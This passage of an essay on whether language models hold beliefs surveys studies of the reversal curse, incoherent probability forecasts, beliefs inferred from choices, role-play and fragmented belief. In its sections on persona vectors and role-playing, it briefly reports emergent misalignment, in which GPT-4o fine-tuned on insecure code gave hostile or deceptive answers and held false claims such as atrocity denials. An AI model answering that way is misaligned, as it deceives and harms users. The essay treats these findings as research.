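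They trained models with between 1.1 million and about 1 billion parameters, dividing the text equally among the vocabularies. Models with more vocabularies learned more slowly and made worse predictions at the end of training. To reach one particular level of accuracy, a model with eight vocabularies needed 5 times as many training steps as the same model with one. If it had learned each vocabulary completely separately, it would have needed roughly 8 times as many, since each vocabulary received an eighth of the text.

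What the models learned in one vocabulary could have carried over to the others, but ordinary training from random starting values did not produce this. When Howe and Wingate gave each word the same starting values in every vocabulary, training went as fast as with a single vocabulary, even though the values could change independently. They also took a model trained on one vocabulary and copied its values for each word into the others. After a little more training, it did as well with several vocabularies as it had with one.

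Showing the models how the vocabularies corresponded usually didn't help, either. Some models received passages written twice, once in each of two vocabularies. They soon translated almost perfectly but mostly kept learning each vocabulary separately, much like the people who traveled the road between two routes for weeks without joining the routes into one map. In one small model, the paired passages helped only when there were eight vocabularies. In the largest model with eight vocabularies, these passages helped only when they made up at least half of the training text.

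Two changes to training made unification easier. One was weight decay, which pushes parameters toward zero. When three-quarters of the text was in pairs, it lowered the number of vocabularies needed for the pairs to help from eight to six. The other was training a model directly to represent matching passages alike. This removed about 83 percent of the extra error with six or eight vocabularies, 26 percent with four and none with two. Howe and Wingate do not know why unification works better with more vocabularies.

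Less artificial text also caused trouble for small models. Those trained on English and Chinese Wikipedia did only slightly better with one common vocabulary than with two completely separate ones. In another test, a model learned facts about 15,000 invented people from short biographies, sometimes together with questions and answers about the same facts:

| Training text | Facts the model could complete in a biography |
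|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Biographies and questions, in separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
| Biographies and questions, in one vocabulary | 18.8% |

The models that were trained on questions answered nearly all of them correctly, so they seem to have had limited capacity for the two formats and to have used it mainly for the easier one.

Which facts these models could use depended on the format of the text, which can be identified in advance. When the formats had separate vocabularies, facts learned in one were almost never available in the other. The formats contained the same facts, so they did not contradict each other. But separate copies make contradiction possible, because a correction could change one copy but not the other, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum suppose happens in people. Howe and Wingate did not test this. They also ran most of their experiments only once, and allow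 that compartmentalization may disappear in larger models. But they cite a 2025 study by Goldman and colleagues, in which leading models that answered without reasoning first consistently failed to recall a fact in other languages when Wikipedia gave it in only one language.

### Facts that work in one direction

The best-known failure of access in language models is that a model trained on a fact stated in one order often can't recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, extra training on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the description before the name. The model then gave the right name for a description 96.7 percent of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1 percent of the time. GPT-4 could identify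 a real celebrity's parent in 79 percent of cases, but could identify the celebrity from the parent in only 33 percent. It could easily reverse a statement that appeared in its prompt. This is a limit on access rather than a contradiction, like Jack's when he could recall his neighbor's apartment from her name but not her name from her apartment.

The gap has since become much smaller. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the crucial word. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts by this measure. The researchers then asked direct questions, which follow the order of the original text, and reverse questions, which go the other way. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave these results on facts it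 had stored:

| | Direct questions | Reverse questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 82.9% | 74% | 9 points |
| Answer after reasoning | About 95% | About 93% | 2 points |

"Reasoning" here means text the model generates for itself before it answers. Rewording the questions made no significant difference, but obscure facts were much harder to recall than popular ones. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63.3 percent of those from the least visited.

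In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had linked the facts in both directions but had trouble recalling them. Calderon and Yona (2026) write for general readers in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* that "The reversal curse is a recall problem." But a one-way link would be enough to pass a multiple-choice test. A model that can name the club where Oasis first played, but can't name the band when given the club, could still pick Oasis from a list by recalling where each band first played. Reasoning may help in the same way, by producing likely bands to check.

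The comparison with 2023 is also uneven, because a fact from Wikipedia may appear elsewhere in the training text in the opposite order. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) avoided this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* by training small models on invented facts in one order only. With ordinary next-word training, the models still answered almost no reverse questions. Training them to fill in hidden words raised the score on invented celebrities to 86.4 percent in one model and 45 percent in another, but only if the hidden words sometimes included the name that the reverse question asked for. Inside the models, this training seems to have added a second entry for the reversed fact instead of making one entry work both ways, although the tests could not rule out a more complicated link between the two.

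The reversal curse persists when a small model learns a fact in only one order, but it has little effect on which questions about Wikipedia facts a recent large model can answer after reasoning. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that ordinary sentences are rarely reversible. For example, "a mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point if you swap the two illnesses. This may explain why models do not learn a general rule for reversing sentences, but the description of Uriah Hawthorne fitted only one person, so it was reversible.

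Berglund and colleagues assumed that people who learn that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. There is some evidence that people do reverse what they learn. In *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, Navarro and Wasserman (2025) had 60 people learn which color pattern to choose when they saw a certain object, and which object to choose when they saw a certain pattern. The reverse of a correct pairing was often wrong. These reversed pairings interfered with people's choices, which suggests that people had formed them without any training in that direction. Pigeons in an earlier study showed no such interference.

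But these people were choosing between two options on a screen, and the models that Calderon and colleagues tested had no special trouble with reverse questions in that format either. People can also struggle to recall things in reverse when they aren't given options, as when they try to recite the alphabet backward. GPT-3 still differed from people, who can often answer both questions after one mention of Tereshkova. Training GPT-3 on thirty wordings in one order did not help it answer questions in the reverse order.

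### Forecasts that cannot all be right

One-way recall leaves gaps in what a model can answer, but models also give conflicting answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall within a certain range. In one particularly bad case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two combined. The last number should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833.

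A bettor could exploit this mistake at the model's own prices by buying a ticket on the first range for 40 cents and one on the second for 38.33 cents, then selling the model a ticket on the combined range for 81.67 cents. Each ticket pays a dollar if the return falls in its range, so the payouts cancel whatever happens to the stock, and the bettor keeps 3.34 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and it is possible only when the probabilities are incoherent.

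Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit, per dollar bet, that someone could make by betting against a model's answers. Over 14 related questions about each stock, it averaged about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The other models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between, so newer and more capable models were not always more coherent. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, however.

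Chance explains little of this, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of the questions. Its contradictions depended on how the researchers asked. Each question normally went to the model in a separate conversation, where it couldn't see its other answers. When all 14 questions appeared in one prompt, the incoherence almost vanished, much as Lewis's did when he considered his three beliefs together. Questions that linked two stocks or several days increased the incoherence. Most irrelevant remarks, such as that the person asking felt optimistic or that their phone battery was at 70 percent, also increased it, in some cases by a factor of ten. If a number like that pulls every answer toward 70, the model can give a stock a probability above one half of rising and also of not rising.

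These conditions are identifiable, but there is no evidence in the results that they sort the answers into a few coherent sets like Lewis's two maps. The model seems to have made a new estimate for each question.

Reasoning may reduce such conflicts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a study by Tak and colleagues, which found that violations of the standard rules for rational preferences were widespread, but that models followed the rules substantially better when they reasoned for longer.

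### Beliefs inferred from choices

A model's bets can also conflict with the probabilities it states. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave the models the market's odds and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. Each model bet at most 79 percent of the time on the side its stated probability favored, and the GPT models often chose the other side in most of their bets. Yet each model's choices of side were stable, with a correlation of around 85 to 90 percent between its bets when told to maximize money and its bets when given a more cautious goal.

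However, the models saw the odds only when they bet, and the prompt described the market as fair, which gave them a reason to revise their estimates. Suppose a model gives an event a 70 percent chance and the market odds imply 60 percent. The model might reasonably move to 65, but it should still bet on the event. It would have no reason to prefer either side only if it moved all the way to 60. The odds could explain some of the mismatches, but the stable pattern in the bets would then need another explanation, such as a tendency to back the favorite.

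The same models updated their estimates badly. They estimated the chance that a patient had diabetes from some of the patient's measurements, and then again after seeing the rest. Bayes' theorem determines what the second estimate should be, given the first and the model's own estimates of how likely the new measurements are with and without the disease. The models' actual second estimates differed from this by an average of up to 30 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate also predicted the diagnosis less well than the first. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, by Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, reports the more favorable result that updates fit the theorem better as models get larger.

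Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found much more coherence in the strongest models they tested. They inferred a model's belief from many responses rather than treating any single answer as its belief. The models had to decide whether to test patients for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. For each of 500 cases in each task, a model gave 16 responses to different prompts, of which three were probability judgments and 13 were yes-or-no decisions.

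Smolin and Wilder assumed that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. In one version of their model, the probability *p* of a "yes" is given by

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α + β × (log[*z* / (1 − *z*)] − log[τ / (1 − τ)]).

Here τ is the probability above which the instructions call for a "yes", α is a general leaning toward "yes" or "no", and β measures how closely the decisions follow the belief. Suppose the instructions are to test anyone with a risk above 20 percent, and α is 0. With invented values of β, the equation gives:

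| Inferred belief that the patient is ill | Chance of ordering the test if β = 1 | Chance of ordering the test if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 4% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% | 90% |

Weaker models behaved more like the middle column and stronger ones more like the right-hand column. If the equation could take any form, one number could encode any behavior, and fitting the equation to the responses would prove nothing. The chance of a "yes" therefore has to rise with *z*. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) derives this condition for agents who roughly maximize expected utility.

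The key test was whether an observer could infer *z* from some of a model's responses and use it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time. They stayed accurate even when the researchers had not used that form of decision, or that task, to fit the equation. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the responses combined. Weaker models did much worse on every measure.

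Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in three ways. The instructions either called for a "yes" if the probability was above 20 percent, described a missed case as 4 times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won 4 points or lost 1. All three imply a threshold of 1 / (4 + 1), or 20 percent. Weaker models often needed a higher inferred belief before they bet. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra. Even the weaker models' decisions in each form rose and fell with the same hidden number, so they were not random. Their contradictions depended on the form of the decision, which may also explain some of the bets that Pal and colleagues observed in older models.

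These results are compatible with the incoherent stock forecasts, even though both studies included GPT-5.6 models. Any error larger than rounding allows a Dutch book, but an inferred belief can predict decisions well even if the stated probabilities are off by a few points.

### Changes as the text grows

A model's inferred belief can also change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder studied this in two less capable models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. The reasoning differed at random between attempts, so chance played a large part. But after a given piece of reasoning, a model's answers tended to agree with it. A probability stated after the same reasoning also generally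 predicted the model's decisions better than one stated after different reasoning. This looks more like two people with the same education who have thought a question through differently than like Lewis, who had both of his maps all along.

How consistent a model stays over a longer text seems to depend on its training data. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions on which any option counts as correct, so that problem-solving ability would not affect a model's consistency score. Size alone did not make models more consistent as the text got longer, but extra training on code and mathematics did. The same training also increased logical failures, which the researchers take as a sign that consistent beliefs and outwardly consistent answers differ.

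*When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes three ways a model can fail during a long task: dropping a conclusion that the evidence still supports, keeping one that the evidence has overturned, and letting irrelevant material interfere. The paper reports severe failures in several models that had no special training for the task. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model's probabilities drifted when it began answering the same question over and over, even without new evidence.

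Playing a part can also produce contradictions. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, models were asked to choose a secret target, as in twenty questions, and answer "yes" or "no" to a user's guesses. The target shifted during the game. A person who did this would be cheating or forgetful, but a model may never have settled on a target. It can keep playing by giving answers that would be plausible from someone who had one.

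A change of character is a less likely explanation for the other contradictions. In the reversal experiments, the texts containing the invented facts never disagreed, so there were no rival authors to imitate. Andrews and Sarkar told the models to act as forecasters in every prompt. An optimistic remark might still lead a model to answer as a hopeful investor would, but the remark about the phone battery also increased incoherence, and it suggests no particular character.

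## Does the defense of inconsistent people extend to language models?

When a language model contradicts itself, it is tempting to conclude that it never believed either answer. But Lewis had contradictory beliefs about Princeton, and nobody concludes that he had no beliefs about it. This comparison suggests a parity argument:

1. People who contradict themselves from one situation to another can still have beliefs.
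2. So contradicting oneself in this way is compatible with having beliefs.
3. Language models contradict themselves from one prompt to another.
4. So these contradictions alone do not show that language models lack beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder come close to making this argument. They list the usual complaints about models, such as choices that depend on a problem's framing and probabilities that break the laws of probability, and reply that people do the same things. Five years earlier, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, had defended talk of model beliefs partly because many stricter definitions "exclude many real beliefs held by real people". But they concluded that their own models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. Those models were tiny by current standards, with about 100 million parameters, and were consistent less than 70 percent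 of the time when the researchers reworded a question.

The parity argument removes an objection to the view that models have beliefs, but it gives no positive reason to think they do. Suppose an encyclopedia's article on Nassau Street contradicts its article on the railroad. Lewis's fragmented beliefs could contain the same contradiction, but nobody would infer from this that the encyclopedia has beliefs.

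A model's contradictions can also be evidence, though not proof, that it lacks beliefs. We had overwhelming reason to think that Lewis had beliefs before he said anything about Princeton, but we have no comparable reason to think that a model does. Suppose a certain pattern of contradictions is three times as likely in a system without beliefs as in one with them. Seeing that pattern should lower someone's confidence that the system has beliefs from 99 percent to 97 percent, or from 50 percent to 25 percent. A skeptic can therefore accept every step of the parity argument and still treat the contradictions as evidence that the model lacks beliefs.

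### Aiming at the truth

The most direct challenge to parity comes from Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*. They point out that we can learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though the snow knows nothing about it. Even a state that represents the world need not be a belief. On their account, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, but someone who only imagines it is not.

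A model that has only learned to predict text may have no beliefs. It might contain representations of the world, but they serve their function whenever they help predict the text, whether or not they are true. Hofweber and colleagues argue that further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, because the model's internal states can then acquire the function of being true and so become beliefs.

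Unlike people, who learn from a world that contains no contradictions, language models learn from text that is full of them. When a model that only predicts text contradicts itself, it may be doing what it was trained to do, in which case the demand for coherence doesn't apply to it and the contradiction isn't irrational. The demand does apply to a model trained to be truthful, but such a model has usually learned from inconsistent text first. If it contradicts itself, we can't easily tell whether it has failed to be coherent or succeeded in reproducing its training text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest telling these apart by training new models on text whose inconsistency researchers control.

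Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, put less weight on a system's purpose. Evolution selected human ancestors for reproduction rather than true belief, yet people track the truth in some areas because it is useful. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. If they are right, the difference in training explains why models might be less coherent than people, but it doesn't rule out beliefs even in a model that only predicts text.

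Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure a model's credences. Ask whether a proposition *p* is true, and let *A* be the total probability the model gives to answers that agree and *D* the total for answers that disagree. Its credence in *p* is

*A* / (*A* + *D*).

Suppose someone asks a model whether *p* is true, and it gives 72 percent probability to "yes", 18 percent to "no" and the rest to evasive replies. Its credence in *p* is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8. If it gives 54 percent to "yes" and 36 percent to "no" when asked about the negation of *p*, its credence in the negation is 0.6. The two credences should add up to 1 but add up to 1.4.

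The philosopher James Joyce proved that anyone who aims at accuracy has a reason to avoid such credences. One can measure inaccuracy by squaring the distance between each credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one) and adding the results:

| | Inaccuracy if *p* is true | Inaccuracy if *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Credences of 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 | 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 |
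| Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent pair is more accurate either way. Hofweber and colleagues think this argument applies to a truth-seeking model just as it does to a person.

### Coherent enough, and in one way

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like, all of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

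- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is close to logically consistent and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to write.

Their example of use involves two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If researchers alter the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" so that it registers as false, the model should start recommending the $75 player as the cheaper one.

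Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people are not perfectly coherent, only coherent enough for the idea of belief to be useful, which leaves room for holding models to the same standard as people. But they require coherence partly because it lets us understand a model as seeing the world in roughly one way. Lewis saw Princeton in two ways, so to count him as a believer, we have to apply the coherence requirement within each fragment of his beliefs. We should then be able to do the same for a model.

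Uniformity concerns subject matter, so it does not require a model to give the same answers in every conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time. They also allow that a model that tracked the truth with a patchwork of methods would have beliefs in "some sense", though not a single belief-like representation.

The conditions are harder to meet than they look. Researchers search for such representations with probes, small programs that use a model's internal activity to classify the sentence it is processing as true or false. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were more than 80 percent accurate on simple facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had evidently detected something that was only correlated with truth in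 the original sentences.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) are more confident that models represent the world than that they have stable enough dispositions to act. One of their main examples of representation is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent. As for dispositions, behavior in games suggests that models can plan toward goals, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive.

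Lewis's case helps with this second doubt, because he had no single disposition to point north. Behavior that changes with the prompt is compatible with a model having beliefs, as long as the behavior is stable for prompts of the same kind.

### What each account of fragments implies

Access tables don't depend on how a mind works inside, so a theorist could draw one up for a language model, with kinds of prompt as the access conditions. Hofweber and colleagues' formula could supply the credences for each row, because it gives a different number when different text comes before the question. But Elga and Rayo require the credences in a row to obey the laws of probability, and the formula doesn't guarantee this.

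A table also predicts behavior only when combined with someone's desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman propose that a chatbot in a conversation wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue whatever goals the prompt sets (described in Beckmann and Butlin 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). Combined with these desires, a table could predict much of what a chatbot does, which would satisfy a dispositionalist but not a representationalist.

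Hoek's view that beliefs are answers to questions would explain why the incoherent stock forecasts became almost coherent when a model was given all the questions together. It would not explain why an irrelevant remark changed the model's answers to the same question.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum treat fragments as structures in memory, so on their view, whether the defense extends to a language model depends on what researchers find inside it. Beckmann and Butlin review work on "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. Other researchers traced such changes to persona vectors. Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on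 code could not have created all those answers. They conclude that the model must already have contained many paths of inference, some contradictory, and that a shift along the vector made a different set available.

This resembles a person opening a different fragment on entering a café. But Beckmann and Butlin also suggest that a model's characters share most of their machinery. If so, a model would have one store with a switch that controls access to it, which is closer to Bendaña's minimal version of fragmentation than to separate stores.

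The switch may affect what a model represents as true. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model process a prewritten conversation about whether it was conscious. At the start, a probe rated "no" as the more factual answer to whether the model had subjective experiences, but by the end it rated "yes" higher. The ratings for basic science, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, hardly changed. When the model processed a scripted argument between a speaker who claimed to be conscious and one who denied it, the ratings swung back and forth. This is the closest thing to Lewis's two maps that anyone has found inside a model, although the probe may have registered what each speaker would say rather than what the model represented as true.

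### Playing Darwin

Norby complained that the idea of fragments makes belief too easy to attribute, and role-play by language models strengthens this complaint. A model can play Charles Darwin and assert that light travels through an invisible ether. If a fragment is just whatever guides behavior in some circumstances, the model believes in the ether whenever it plays Darwin. Since it can play almost anyone, it would have a fragment for every character it could imitate.

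One can answer this charge by testing how far the character's claims reach. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They put a false claim that the character would have accepted into the model's mouth, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim, and used probes to measure how far the training had moved such claims from the typical score of a false sentence (0) toward that of a true one (1). They ran similar tests on a model with emergent misalignment, using other claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

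| Training | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim | Shift toward "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 14.2% | 34.5% | 0.05 |
| Deeper training in the character's outlook | 62.3% | 70.1% | 0.12 |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 |

The model with 300 practice answers acted like someone who talks about "the man with the gold tooth" to keep a conversation going. It stayed in character when asked who it was, but usually abandoned the character's false claims under mild pressure. It didn't believe in the ether in any sense a fragmentationist needs to recognize. Emergent misalignment looks more like a change of belief, because the false claims guided the model's reasoning and its internal activity changed.

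Accounts of belief differ most on the model with deeper training. It defended and used the character's claims about as much as the misaligned model did, which a dispositionalist should count as evidence of belief, but its internal representation of truth, as measured by probes, changed much less. This model still had a prompt telling it to play the character, so it may have been acting more convincingly without believing the claims. Probes are also imperfect evidence. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might track how likely a statement is to appear in text instead of whether the model believes it.

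### Which entity would have the beliefs

In Lewis's case, one person clearly held the contradictory beliefs. But when two people get contradictory answers from the same chatbot, it is unclear whether one believer has contradicted itself or two believers disagree. Wilder asks on his blog whether a model is a platform that simulates many agents or a single agent whose beliefs underlie all its characters. Contradictions between characters would count against the coherence of a single agent, but not against a platform.

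The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the obvious candidate, the model itself (its fixed parameters, or weights), partly because the weights do not change during a conversation and partly because they produce very different behavior in different conversations. The hardware is no better a candidate, because one conversation may pass through servers in several states and a single chip handles several conversations at once.

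That makes the individual conversation more attractive. Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the same weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting partner we seem to be talking to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also keeps the results of its earlier processing and draws on them as it writes. For instance, when Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line and guided the words leading up to the rhyme.

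The believer could also be a character the model plays. In long conversations, chatbots sometimes start to describe themselves as conscious, and Chalmers calls this character Aura. Beckmann and Butlin took such a conversation and edited the model's stored traces of its own earlier replies without changing the text. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original traces and a language model with the edited ones. Beckmann and Butlin consider two ways of identifying a believer with a character. One counts a separate believer in each conversation, and the other treats Aura as the same mind wherever it appears.

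The choice determines which contradictions need defending:

| Candidate believer | Two conversations conflict | The character changes within a conversation, and the answers conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One believer is inconsistent | One believer is inconsistent |
| The conversation | Two believers disagree | One believer is inconsistent or has changed its mind |
| The character in one conversation | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree |
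| The character in all conversations | One inconsistent believer, if the character is the same | Two believers disagree |

Most of the contradictions that researchers have found arose in separate conversations, so someone who identifies the believer with the conversation doesn't need fragments to excuse them. The defense matters most to someone who identifies the believer with the weights or with a character that spans conversations. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who tell Aura incompatible things about a recent event. They compare Aura to a person who believes different things at different times, since in both cases different experiences explain the different beliefs. But a person normally remembers the earlier belief and can compare it with the later one, while neither of Aura's conversations has access to the other.

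Evidence about what models share between conversations is mixed. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's answers after one piece of reasoning helped predict its decisions after another, so separate runs of the same model tend to have similar opinions. Sturgeon and colleagues' shallow role-players also kept much the same representation of truth while playing different characters. Both results suggest that something persists in the weights, but emergent misalignment shows that training can change it.

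Asking the model is unlikely to settle the matter. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models on five accounts of what "I" refers to, including the weights, the current instance and the family of related models. If a model's answer depends on which account its developers chose, that answer is not independent evidence about which account is right.

### The four features in models

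The defense of people with inconsistent beliefs relied on their having a small number of coherent fragments of belief, stable conditions for accessing each fragment, and the capacity to integrate them. Language models have these features to varying degrees.

The analogy is strongest for coherence, at least in the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder predicted these models' responses well from a single inferred belief, and adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. But they examined one proposition at a time, and a coherent fragment also needs connections among many beliefs. The stock forecasts show that even recent models can give closely related estimates that conflict.

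Some access conditions in models are stable, such as the language of a question and the order in which it presents a fact. Others are unstable, such as an irrelevant remark that changes a forecast. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* reports that most of the models tested did not hold on to basic commitments in science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. Some recent models did better but still abandoned them under pressure. Pressure could be an access condition too, if it reliably produced the same answers. The models may also have only been agreeable, as a tired person might be at the end of an argument.

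Whether language models have only a few fragments is largely untested. In one study that Beckmann and Butlin discuss, researchers had three models play 275 roles and measured their internal activity. Four dimensions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among the roles in one model, compared with 8 and 19 in the others. But even a few dimensions can distinguish many fragments, just as two coordinates can locate any place on a map. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three stable characters: the helpful assistant, the malicious character of emergent misalignment, and Aura. Nobody has shown that a short list of characters predicts a model's answers to new factual questions, as two maps would predict Lewis's directions.

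The analogy is weakest for integration. Lewis's correction stayed with him, but a model may reconcile its estimates in one conversation and still start the next with the old conflict unless someone supplies the earlier text. Developers can retrain a model, but Hofweber and colleagues point out that retraining changes the model from outside and is not a change of mind in response to reasons.

Even an outside correction should spread to related beliefs. Hase and colleagues tested this by changing a model's answer about whether a viper is a vertebrate. They then checked whether its answer about a viper having a brain changed to match and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. They found many cases in which changing one answer altered unrelated ones. Their models were far smaller than today's. A closer parallel to Lewis would be to show a current model two conflicting answers it gave in separate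 conversations, let it decide between them, and see whether its answers in the rest of the conversation follow from its decision.
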